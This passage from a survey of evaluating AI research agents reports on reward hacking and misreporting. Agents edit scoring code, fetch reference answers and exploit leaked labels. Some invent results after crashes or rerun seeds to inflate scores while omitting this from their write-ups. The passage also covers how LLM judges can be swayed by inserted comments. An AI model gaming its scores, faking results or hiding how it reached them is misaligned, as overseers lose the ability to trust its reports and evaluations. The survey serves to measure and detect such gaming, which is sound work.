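DeltaML-Bench uses language models in two further layers of its audit. In the first, which is optional, a model reads the solution's code, and the audit invalidates the submission if the model is more than 70% confident that the code contains cheating. In the last layer, a model reads the record of the whole run, including commands, files and timestamps, and passes or fails it. Moukpe and colleagues did not measure how many honest runs their audit flags or how many gamed runs it misses, so their published gaming rates could be too high or too low.

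METR found suspicious runs in two ways and then reviewed them by hand. On RE-Bench, reviewers looked for unusually high scores. If they found gaming, they read every run of that task, which turned up many attempts at gaming that had not produced a high score. On HCAST, a set of software tasks where scores cannot exceed 1, a language model read the agents' outputs and flagged suspicious ones. Both methods produced many false alarms.

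METR compared the two methods on one set of RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model. Both found the same two gamed runs. The language model also found two that the score check missed, and the score check found one that the language model missed. A technique from wildlife surveys gives a rough estimate of the total, including runs that both missed. If the two methods detect runs independently, the estimate is 3 × 4 / 2, or six, compared with the five they found. With so few runs the estimate is very uncertain, and the true total is probably higher if both methods tend to miss the same subtle cases.

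Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable alternative. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning also often did not mention the cheating. METR had better results with reasoning in a 2025 pilot with OpenAI. A classifier searched the reasoning behind 2,752 responses from the o3 model, and METR found that the most suspicious examples contained reasoning about gaming. But reading those examples gives little indication of how many cases the classifier missed.

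Chen and colleagues checked their language-model judge against human reviewers. The judge's verdict matched the reviewers' in 197 of the 214 rounds of work where the reviewers had a clear majority. It missed 15 cases of gaming and raised 2 false alarms, so it is more likely to undercount gaming than to overcount it.

Even a judge that rarely raises false alarms can wrongly flag many long runs. A run in AgentPressureBench has up to 30 rounds, and one flagged round flags the whole run. If a judge had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each honest round, independently of the others, it would flag 26% of honest 30-round runs. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by having a second, stronger model review the rounds that the first had flagged.

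Finding the exact point in a log where gaming took place is also hard. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents HackBench, a benchmark developed at Meta that tests whether a language model can identify the commands an agent used to cheat. It has 169 logs, according to the technology journalist 杨 in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (2026). The typical log is over a million characters long and contains one cheating command, and logs have 264 commands on average.

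The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached an F1 score of about 65 out of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of cheating commands that a model flags and the share of its flags that are correct. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 61, and the other models scored below 53. Some of them flagged many legitimate commands, while others missed much of the cheating.

In 128 of the 169 logs, the researchers had inserted the cheating themselves, and inserted cheating may be easier or harder to find than an agent's own. Deciding whether a run contains any cheating is also easier than naming the command, and newer models may do better at both. Still, the result gives evaluators good reason to have a person check the passages a language model flags and read some of the unflagged logs too.

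*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) makes detection more certain by planting traps, such as a folder that seems to contain leaked solutions or tests. If an agent opens the folder, there is no doubt about what it did. But the method detects only planted shortcuts, so its rates of gaming are lower bounds.

### How often evaluators find gaming

Published rates range from zero to more than half of runs:

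| Benchmark and agents | What the evaluators counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaML-Bench, both models with ARG | runs flagged by the audit | 0% |
| OWE-Bench, 14 models | attempts, whether or not they succeeded | 1.3% |
| Flight-delay task, 3 scaffolds with 2 models | submitted code that broke the data rules | 3.2% |
| DeltaML-Bench, GPT-5 with Modular | runs flagged by the audit | 9.4% to 10.9% |
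| RE-Bench, o3 | attempts that METR found | about 30% |
| AgentPressureBench, 13 models | use of public labels as a shortcut | 30.4% |
| DeltaML-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 with Modular | runs flagged by the audit | 33.3% to 47.9% |
| BAITBENCH, 7 agents | submissions that exploit the shortcut or fail to generalise | 57.1% |

The studies used different models, tasks and definitions, so the table doesn't rank the agents by honesty. Every BAITBENCH task deliberately includes a shortcut, whereas OWE-Bench's reviewers tried to remove shortcuts before release.

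In DeltaML-Bench, the scaffold made the largest difference. The audit flagged 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs with the Modular scaffold and a 12-hour limit, but none of the 576 runs with ARG. Moukpe and colleagues, who developed ARG, did not test which part of it might be responsible and do not claim that it prevents gaming elsewhere. With ARG, Claude more than doubled the published result on the text-summarisation task, and the audit found nothing wrong. The gain may be real, but readers cannot know how often the audit would have missed a false one.

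METR found gaming in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, but the rate on RE-Bench was more than 43 times higher. On one RE-Bench task, o3 gamed the score at some point in every run. The methods included changing the scoring code, obtaining the reference answer and interfering with how time was measured. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because agents could read the entire scoring function, but the tasks were also harder and the scaffold was different. People who attempted METR's tasks were paid for good scores, yet METR knows of only one who gamed a task in a similar way.

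The AgentPressureBench results cover 1,326 runs by 13 models. Chen and colleagues report 403 gamed runs in their results section but 462 in their conclusion. The rates they give for each model family fit the lower number. All 34 tasks had at least one gamed run, and Llama 3.3 70B was the only model that never gamed a task. GPT models mostly copied the public labels into their predictions, while Claude models more often trained on them.

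The rate of gaming also varied with the simulated user's tone. In a smaller experiment with 12 runs per setting, 25% of runs had gamed the task by the fifth round when the user was polite, 75% when the user was demanding, and 42% when the user was openly abusive. The rate did not simply rise with pressure, but 12 runs per setting are too few to be sure of the pattern.

Chen and colleagues found that better-performing models gamed more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across the 13 models (1 would mean identical rankings). Two other evaluations do not show this pattern. AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and in OWE-Bench, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, 5.3%, but ranks eighth of fourteen. A developer's training methods may matter more than capability. In October 2026, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model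 ‘cheats’* reported results from CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety benchmark that is not specific to machine learning. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, Gemini and DeepSeek models 75%, and Grok 78%.

### Whether a prohibition helps

Chen and colleagues tested three versions of the instructions on four models and three tasks, running each combination once, for 12 runs per version. The agents gamed all 12 runs with the standard instructions and 9 when the instructions described the public labels as part of a held-out test. They gamed one when the instructions explicitly banned using the labels for training, tuning or prediction. The effect is large, but with one gamed run in 12, the 95% interval for the gaming rate is 0.2% to 38%.

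Prohibitions worked much less well in BAITBENCH. A rule against gains from leakage, duplicated rows or repeated entities reduced the gaming rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the change. Its rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8 points, which could be chance. Requiring agents to record whether each experiment was valid did not help. METR found that telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect on one RE-Bench task.

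The wording may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues banned one easily recognised act, whereas an agent in BAITBENCH had to work out why its score had risen and then give up the gain. But agents do not always obey a specific ban. BAITBENCH's basic instructions forbade agents from using the test labels, yet in the task where the labels were coin flips, agents often read them to compare candidate models. Prasad and colleagues did not count this as gaming unless it affected the submission.

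Some agents also appear not to have noticed the shortcut. Both judges considered 681 BAITBENCH runs to be gaming, and in 404 of those the agent named the specific shortcut or questioned the method's validity. Those 404 runs are 32% of all 1,258, well below the headline rate of 57.1%. They are not an exact count of knowing violations, because an agent may have noticed a shortcut without mentioning it. In 291 of the 404, the agent named the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy.

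### How to count a flagged run

Evaluators differ in how they count a run they believe was gamed. DeltaML-Bench and OWE-Bench give it zero. According to Cole and colleagues, PostTrainBench gives it the original model's score. METR leaves high-scoring gamed runs out of its reported results. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report both the average for runs that followed the rules and the share of runs that broke them.

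In an invented example, two agents each make ten runs at a task where the unimproved model scores 30. Agent A makes seven honest runs that average 62 and three gamed runs that score 95. Agent B's ten runs are all honest and average 55.

| Rule for gamed runs | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the score | 71.9 | 55.0 | A |
| Count as zero | 43.4 | 55.0 | B |
| Count as the unimproved model | 52.4 | 55.0 | B |
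| Exclude | 62.0 | 55.0 | A |
| Report separately | 62.0, with 30% gamed | 55.0, with 0% gamed | depends on the use |

Giving a gamed run the original model's score makes sense if the user checks each result, because that user would discard the gamed result and keep the original model. On benchmarks where zero means no improvement, such as OWE-Bench and DeltaML-Bench, that score is zero. On a raw scale such as accuracy, a zero would penalize the run further, because the original model would have scored higher.

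Excluding gamed runs gives an estimate of the quality of an agent's honest work, but the estimate can be too high if the agent games a task only when honest work fails. If Agent A would have scored 35 in its three gamed runs by working honestly, its true average would be 53.9, and Agent B would be better. Exclusion also leaves nothing to score if every run of a task is gamed, as with o3 on one RE-Bench task. The evaluator then has to drop the task, which changes the benchmark for that agent.

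Penalizing flagged runs makes the audit's false alarms more harmful. If the audit wrongly flagged one of B's runs, scoring that run as the unimproved model would lower B's average to 52.5, almost the same as A's 52.4. Scoring it as zero would lower the average to 49.5, while excluding it would leave the expected average at 55. Anyone running a benchmark that gives flagged runs zero, as DeltaML-Bench does, therefore needs to know how often its audit wrongly flags runs.

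Gaming can also change how real agents rank. On the flight-delay task with the model GLM-5.3 Flash, Hermes averaged 74.3 and OpenCode 74.2 when all runs counted. Without the runs that broke the rules, OpenCode led 74.0 to 73.8, which would reverse their order on a leaderboard. Both gaps are far too small to show which agent is better.

In OWE-Bench, the choice of how to count gamed runs did not affect the ranking. Language models read all 2,912 attempts, and people checked every finding that counted and confirmed 38 attempts at gaming. Only eight of those had earned any score, and setting them to zero lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points. Cole and colleagues published the original scores with their audit data, so readers can apply a different rule.

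A few gamed runs can matter much more when scores have no ceiling or when only the best attempt counts. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite another evaluation of o3, in which METR found gaming in 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks. Counting those seven scores would have put o3 well above the human experts.

How to count a gamed run also depends on what the score is meant to show. The run is a failure if the score measures how useful an agent is to someone who checks its work, but it is closer to missing data if the score measures what the agent can do, because an agent that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the work. A safety assessment that scored many gamed runs as zero could therefore underestimate the agent's abilities. AISI reports that gaming significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that in the worst case gaming can invalidate an evaluation entirely.

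## Grading code and reports with rubrics and language-model judges

The graders described so far compute a score from predictions, a trained model or a program's output, but some research tasks can't be scored this way. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a published machine-learning paper and asked them to write code from scratch that reproduces its results. An agent might implement the method correctly, run half of the experiments and match one table, and no formula can calculate from its code how much of the paper it replicated.

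Evaluators of code and reports usually write a rubric. A language-model judge checks the submission against each requirement, and a program combines the verdicts. Starace and colleagues found that a human expert needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt.

### From rubric items to a score

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for research agents, includes tasks that run from a research question to a finished report. In one, the agent must find out whether prompts that work well for large language models also help smaller ones classify text. It submits a report, its code, and the files the code produced, such as datasets and tables of results. The rubric covers whether the agent carried out the necessary steps, such as using the right dataset and choosing the right baseline. Software generated the rubrics, and people checked and corrected them.

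Suppose a rubric has 12 required items, all weighted equally, and the judge marks 10 as met. The score is 10/12, or 0.83, which means the judge found support for 83% of the required steps. It doesn't directly measure the overall quality of the research, and even a score of 1 wouldn't show that the research question was worth asking. An agent that leaves out an error analysis and a secondary metric gets the same score as one that leaves out the main baseline and the significance test, even though the second agent's report can't support its conclusion without them.

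The judge examines the report, the code and the output files separately. For each item, it decides whether that source shows the step was done, shows it was not, or has no evidence either way. The item counts as met only if at least one source shows it and none contradicts it. A step that the report omits can therefore still earn credit if the code contains it. From the published breakdown of verdicts, it is possible to work out what each source would have earned alone:

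| Evidence | Share of items credited |
|---|---|
| Report alone | 60% |
| Code alone | 35% |
| Output files alone | 51% |
| All three, with the cross-check | about 48% |

In 16% of cases, the report appeared to satisfy a rubric item but the code or files contradicted it. More than a quarter of the credit given from reports alone would have been wrong.

A person checked 50 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 92% of them (95% interval 81% to 98%). In the mistakes Bragg and colleagues describe, the judge was too lenient. For example, it accepted a vague mention in the report, or code that missed an important detail of the experiment.

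An agent can meet most rubric items and still complete few projects. In *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested their own system on the harder version of these tasks. It met 416 of 507 required items, or 82%, but met every item on only 4 of the 40 tasks. These figures are consistent, since the tasks averaged 12.7 items, and an independent 82% chance of meeting each item would lead to about 8% of tasks, or three of the 40, being complete. The system most often fell short on repeated runs, specified metrics, outside resources such as particular models, and ablations, which are experiments that remove part of a method to measure its contribution.

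The judge's mistakes also affect the completion rate more than the item score. If a judge wrongly rejected 5% of the items an agent had met, a perfect submission with 12 items would count as complete only 54% of the time.

*ResearchFlow-Eval* (October 2026) makes the verdicts easier to check. Each item names the file that should contain the evidence, and the judge, Claude Opus 5, must give a rating from 0 to 4 and the location of what it found. The benchmark also compares the claims an agent reports as established with those the judge accepts, to show how far the agent overstated its results.

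### PaperBench's weighted tree

PaperBench uses 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference, and an author of each paper helped to write its rubric. Each rubric is a tree. Its root is the replication of the paper's main contributions, and its branches divide that into parts such as the method and the individual experiments. The leaves, 8,316 across all 20 rubrics, are requirements that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The judge marks each leaf 0 or 1, and each branch receives the weighted average of the scores below it. The agent does not see the rubric.

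In an invented example, the rubric has three branches: preparing the data, with a weight of 1, implementing the method, with a weight of 3, and matching the results, with a weight of 2. An agent completes the first branch, two-thirds of the second and none of the third. Its score is

(1 × 1 + 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 0) / 6 = 50%.

If the results had a weight of 6, the same submission would score 30%. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be just as valid, so a score of 50% depends on one particular set of choices about what matters.

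Before grading, the benchmark software copies the code to a fresh machine and runs a script that the agent had to supply. Some of the rubric's leaves cover whether the code appears to implement a requirement correctly, others whether an experiment ran, and others whether the results agree with the paper's. Only about 7% of the leaves concern the results, but their weights can give them a larger share of the score.

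The fresh run separates results that the code produces from numbers the agent left in a file beforehand. But a program could also write invented numbers during the fresh run. The judge could miss this, because when it checks a result it receives the agent's script, the log and the new output files but not the rest of the source code.

### Testing the judges against people

To test their judge, Starace and colleagues graded replication attempts for five papers by hand and compared their grades with the judge's on each leaf of the rubric. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.49. Grading with o3-mini cost $66 per paper, compared with an estimated $1,200 for an expert.

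The judge's F1 score varied widely by type of leaf, which the overall figure doesn't show. It was 0.94 for matching results, 0.82 for whether experiments ran, and 0.72 for whether the code was correct, which is what a benchmark of research engineering most needs the judge to assess.

Judges have improved since then. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,458 pairs of an agent's output and a rubric item, each with a verdict from human annotators. It measured judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met items a judge accepts and the share of unmet items it rejects. On research reports, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7%, and the human annotators averaged 94.5% against the final labels. On logs of coding work, the best judge, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%, and the annotators averaged 90.5%.

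Coding is harder to judge partly because the logs are longer. They averaged 49,000 tokens, compared with 7,000 for the reports, and the evidence for one item could be spread over many commands and repairs. Peng and colleagues removed items that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, so a judge may do worse on a rubric that still contains such items.

Even a good judge can distort scores, and adding items does not correct the distortion. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of met items and 10% of unmet ones. On average, a submission that meets 80% of its items will score 74% and one that meets 30% will score 34%, so the difference between them shrinks from 50 points to 40.

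Peng and colleagues also tested common ways of running a judge. Asking for verdicts on four or five items at once made every judge tested do worse on the coding logs, often by more than 10 points. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers to the same question helped for the first three to five votes and then made little difference, because further votes repeat a judge's consistent mistakes. An instruction to be strict raised one small model's score on coding by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so an evaluator who changes the judge has to retest the instructions.

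### Invented results in MLR-Bench

The best argument for judges is that they can examine evidence that a final metric leaves out. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) took 201 open-ended research tasks from the topics of machine-learning workshops. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the work from 1 to 10 on qualities such as clarity, novelty and soundness, and the benchmark averaged their scores.

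Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried out the experiments for ten of the tasks. In eight of the ten, the judges found that the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data rather than the assigned experiments. The logs showed that this often happened after a program crashed or a required package would not install. The agent then generated plausible numbers, even when instructed not to invent results.

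Human experts noticed some of these cases because the numbers were implausible, such as a score of 0.65 where random sampling should give about 0.5. The experts mostly read the papers, while the judges also had the code and logs and found more cases. A grader that saw only the reported numbers would have accepted any invented result that looked reasonable.

Ten tasks are too few for a precise rate, and the model dates from early 2025, so the 80% figure is not a reliable estimate for current agents. In a follow-up check that gives the finding some support, human annotators reviewed the judges' evidence for two research agents on the same ten tasks and confirmed faked results in more than half of each agent's papers. Because the annotators started from what the judges had flagged, they could remove false alarms but were unlikely to find cases the judges had missed.

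Chen and colleagues also had ten experienced reviewers score the papers, with two reviewers per paper. The judges' scores differed from a reviewer's by about as much as two reviewers' scores differed from each other, and none of the five statistical tests found a significant difference. This is encouraging, but the sample was small, so the result does not establish that judges and reviewers are interchangeable. Reviewers also disagree with each other a good deal, so it is easy for a judge to differ from them by no more than they differ among themselves.

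### Judged novelty and measured performance

Unlike most report-based benchmarks, MLRC-Bench, the set of seven research competitions, has a measured result for every method. Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 describe the idea behind each agent's code and rate it from 1 to 5 on innovativeness and four other qualities, then compared the ratings with how well the methods performed.

The Spearman rank correlation between rated innovativeness and performance was −0.06, so the ratings did not predict which methods would work. The results were similar whether or not o1 could read the code. The judge also tended to rate the agents' work favourably when the measured results were below the baseline.

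The correlation does not prove that the novelty ratings were wrong. As the survey by Zhang and colleagues points out, effectiveness does not measure novelty. A well-known technique can win a competition, for example. To test the ratings, researchers would need novelty judgments from experts who know the earlier literature. The survey describes one system that retrieves related papers before judging whether an idea is new. That system was 81% accurate on 32 ideas that experts had labelled.

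Evaluators therefore have to calibrate a judge separately for each property they want to score. In another study from the survey, two systems wrote literature reviews that scored 4.42 and 4.20 out of 5 for content. When a language model answered detailed questions using only passages from those reviews, the order reversed, with scores of 1.97 and 3.19 out of 10. A judge's content scores may agree with those of experts but be a poor measure of whether a review contains the information its readers need.

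A judge can also be well calibrated on averages but not on single submissions. For AstaBench's literature questions, Bragg and colleagues compared a judge's ranking of six systems with experts' preferences. The published correlation implies that the judge and the experts agreed on 11 of the 15 pairs of systems, or on 9 of 10 when one system that the experts consistently disliked is excluded. On individual questions where the experts had a clear favourite, the judge agreed with them 68% of the time. Such a judge is more useful for ranking systems over many questions than for deciding whether one answer is good.

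### Self-preference, code errors and inserted text

One of the reasons Cole and colleagues kept judges out of OWE-Bench was that a judge may favour its own outputs, and MLR-Bench has a result that fits this concern. The study compared two research agents, AI Scientist-v2 and the benchmark's own MLR-Agent, on ten tasks, and the judges gave these overall scores out of 10:

| Agent | Gemini judge | Claude judge | Average |
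|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.25 |
| MLR-Agent | 2.2 | 5.7 | 3.95 |

The Claude judge preferred MLR-Agent, whose experiments Claude Code had run, but this comparison was not designed to test self-preference, and the two agents differ in many other ways. In another comparison in the same paper, the Gemini judge favored papers written by Claude over papers written by Gemini, with average scores of 3.5 and 2.3. To isolate the bias, researchers would have to compare a judge's scores with human scores of the same work and check whether the judge overrates its own developer's models.

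Using several judges from different developers can reveal large disagreements and correct individual mistakes. The disagreements are visible only if the evaluator publishes each judge's scores, because averages of 4.25 and 3.95 look like a near tie even when the judges disagree sharply. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right 97% of the time. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding logs. That is still more than independent errors would overlap, so the real gain would be smaller.

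The most useful way to catch mistakes in code is to run it as well as read it. PaperBench has a cheaper version in which the judge only reads the code. One agent built on o1 scored 43.4% on that version and 24.4% on the full benchmark, where experiments also had to run and produce the right results. The two versions grade different requirements, so the gap does not measure the judge's errors. But o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so the reading-only version is a poor substitute for the full one.

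Text inserted to sway the judge is harder to rule out. An agent could tell the grader in a code comment that a requirement has been met, and a judge that reads the code will also read the comment. AstaBench's cross-check would limit the effect if the code or output files clearly contradicted the comment, and a comment cannot change the results of a fresh run. PaperBench left tests with adversarial submissions to later work, so its judge's F1 score of 0.83 reflects performance on ordinary submissions. An evaluator can measure the weakness by adding such comments to submissions that people have already graded and counting how many of the judge's verdicts change.

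## Deciding whether a higher score supports a research finding

If an agent beats a baseline on hidden data without cheating, and by more than chance would explain, the artifact claim is sound and anyone who needs that model can use it. A method claim needs more evidence, because it is true only if one particular change caused the gain and would help other people who made it.

### Rebuilding one result step by step

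In DeltaML-Bench, the baseline is the figure printed in the original paper, so an agent can beat it in many ways without a new method. In one task, the agent has to beat the paper's accuracy of 76.72%, starting from code that adapts a pretrained image model to recognise types of car. Before accepting a task, Moukpe and colleagues had workers spend 15 to 20 minutes on the code to confirm that training would start on a single GPU. This check doesn't show that the code can reproduce the published accuracy.

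Suppose an agent adds a new term to the training objective and submits a model with an accuracy of 78.6%. Along the way, it also trained for longer and switched to a newer pretrained model. It trained the final version five times with different random seeds, which set details such as the order of the training examples, and submitted the best of the five. To find out what the new term contributed, a researcher could rebuild the result one step at a time. The numbers below the first row are invented, and all except the last are averages over five seeds:

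| Version | Accuracy | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|
| Figure printed in the paper | 76.7% | |
| Original code, rerun on the agent's machine | 77.0% | 0.3 |
| The same, with longer training | 77.4% | 0.4 |
| The same, with a newer pretrained model | 78.0% | 0.6 |
| The same, with the new term | 78.1% | 0.1 |
| The best of the five seeds | 78.6% | 0.5 |

The new term accounts for about a twentieth of the gain. In a real submission, the other explanations are only possibilities until someone tests them, but any one of them alone could explain a score above a published figure.

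Even the 0.1 points may be noise. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the 95% interval for the new term's effect runs from about −0.5 to 0.7 points. Detecting a true gain of 0.1 points would take about 256 training runs of each version, by the formula used earlier to compare agents.

The result of an ablation like this can depend on what else is in the system. If longer training brings much of the same improvement as the new term, the term could add a lot to the original code and almost nothing to the improved version. Testing all eight combinations of the three changes would show this. With five seeds each, that takes 40 training runs, or 80 GPU-hours if each run takes two hours on one GPU, while DeltaML-Bench gives an agent only 6 or 12 hours.

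A published baseline can also be unfairly hard to beat. Moukpe and colleagues accepted code that would take up to 24 hours to train, so an agent with a better method may not have had time to train it fully.

All of these questions remain open for one real run on the car task. The published averages imply that Claude Sonnet 4, with the ARG scaffold and a 12-hour limit, reached an accuracy of about 95% in one of its two runs. The two runs lasted 39 minutes on average, and the audit flagged neither. GPT-5 did not beat the baseline in any of its 12 runs.

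A lucky seed is very unlikely to explain a gain of 18 points. The agent may have found a much better method, but it may have switched to a stronger pretrained model or trained on more labelled photographs than the original experiment allowed. A newer pretrained model could have learned from the test photographs, if they were public when its developers collected its training data. To choose between these explanations, someone would have to read the code and run the original method under the same conditions.

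### Equal effort, other data and earlier work

Comparing a new method with a rerun baseline is still unfair if nobody tuned the baseline. If an agent tests 40 settings of its own method and only one of the old method, its higher score may come from tuning rather than from a better method. The old method should get the same number of trials, and the researcher should choose the best setting of each on validation data.

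In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. Each method was scored by the share it recovered of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, the best of which scored 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days.

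The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would work 112 hours. Some of the agents' lead could therefore come from the amount of searching they did, though it would be surprising if all of it did. The agents also gamed the score in ways the researchers had not expected. A fairer test of the new methods would give agents 800 hours to tune the four old methods.

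The choice of data and metric can matter as much as the effort. In *Autoresearch for Data*, Drugov, Niklaus and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 11,000 hours on H100 GPUs to find the best mixture of training data for a small model that handles images and text. Their two scoring methods ranked different runs first. A claim about a method is stronger if the gain also appears on datasets and metrics the agent did not use in its search. In the flight-delay study, for example, the programs kept only about a third of their gain on the following year's flights.

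A method can work well without being new. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes how an AI system called TTT-Discover made a piece of GPU code used in protein-structure prediction more than 15% faster than the best human version. The expert engineers who had set the task accepted the result as legitimate. They said it used a strategy similar to that of the best human solutions but executed it better, so the gain, though useful, does not come mainly from a new strategy.

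The same article contrasts such gains with Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights that human researchers introduced in 2024. Muon cut training time by 21% in a public speed contest for small language models. A 15% gain and a 21% gain look similar on a leaderboard, so a reader has to know the earlier work to see which contributes more to the field.

### Asking agents to invent a training method

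Two recent studies tested directly whether agents can produce research findings. The first, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes InnovationEval, an experiment in which an agent had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Post-training techniques improve a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text.

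The comparison method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours and had to do the whole project, from the first idea to the final analysis, without internet access.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the gain within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from existing methods that Sol already knew. According to Owen's full report (2026), Fable 5 reached 2%, which is not a meaningful improvement.

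Both models inflated their results. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually make a useless method look better. The car example also involved a lucky seed, but here the transcripts show that the models knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's did not mention them at all.

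The write-ups also described in detail the models' new mechanisms, which had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye found few outright false statements, but the reports misled by omission. Readers would have had to check the logs and the earlier literature to find the problem.

Epoch AI also tried newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the study by partly reimplementing SDPO. It did not say so, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original paper's score, and nor did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. These runs provide little evidence about agents' ability to invent, but they suggest that implementing a known idea is still difficult for them.

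The study covers only one human method, SDPO, and two models that had not seen it. SDPO is also a demanding comparison because it worked well enough to publish. The study doesn't include people who tried to invent a training method and failed, so the 100% score represents a successful attempt and may be far above what a typical researcher would achieve with the same computing time. SDPO's inventors could also read new papers while they worked.

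According to the second study, Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits applied in Epoch AI's test, the model's 2% score may understate what the underlying model could do.

### Asking the original authors to judge

The second study used human graders instead of a metric. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. An agent worked on each question and wrote a paper, which the original authors graded as they would a conference submission. The agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same problems.

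The first question was whether researchers can break a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build a system that warns when changes in the data have made a tabular-data model less accurate. The system had to work without the correct answers for the new data.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, GPU credits and web access. Each agent could request reviews of its drafts from a subagent that saw only the finished paper and from three outside AI reviewing tools. People stepped in to fix a scaffold bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

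The agents did all the engineering. They repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. The literature reviews impressed both sets of original authors, who also recognised some of the agents' first ideas as similar to their own. But the authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections.

Many of the criticisms concern the evidence needed to support a claim about a method. In the warning-system project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". The agent then proposed a simpler detector that outperformed two existing ones on artificial data. On real data, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (guessing gives 0.5), and the paper did not compare it with the existing detectors on that data. In the agent's own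 final review, the subagent had pointed out that the comparisons used reimplementations of the existing methods, which is weaker evidence than outperforming their released code.

In the persona project, the agent did run a fair baseline, giving a rival method the same training budget. The result overturned the paper's main claim. The agent reported this honestly but did not find a better idea to replace the original one.

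Kirgis and colleagues attribute the rejections mainly to the agents' poor judgment about when to persist and when to start again. The persona agent planned to explore for 42 hours but chose an approach after five. The other agent discarded six approaches in its first fourteen hours, usually after small experiments that could not have shown whether the approach worked. The subagent never recommended acceptance in its reviews, and it raised many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

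Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that an agent had hidden or misrepresented an experiment in its paper. In five cases a subagent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught each one. The findings may differ because the studies used different models, because Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to check its subagents' work, or because Epoch AI's agents had the goal of raising a metric.

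### How much two rejected papers can show

Two papers are a very small sample. The whole study had only five runs, counting two pilot runs and a later check. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers to the questions, and were co-authors of the study. They did not grade any human papers under the same conditions, so there is no human rejection rate for comparison. The original authors had also spent months and far more GPU time on their projects.

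Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They published the reviews, and the logs for the paper that is now public, so others can check their reading of the evidence. They also note that the agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results.

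The most serious technical objection is that the agent might have done better with a better scaffold. Two-thirds of the twelve collaborators the team surveyed in advance thought scaffold limitations might explain a failure. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, some outside experts thought a more tightly constrained scaffold would fix part of the problem.

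The team tested once whether OpenClaw was at fault, by giving the warning-system question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. The agent again ran experiments that were too small and produced no new contribution, although it found and used a dataset with real changes over time. It also had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. This result makes a fault specific to OpenClaw less likely. A scaffold designed for research might still do better, for example by forcing an agent to restart after several bad reviews.

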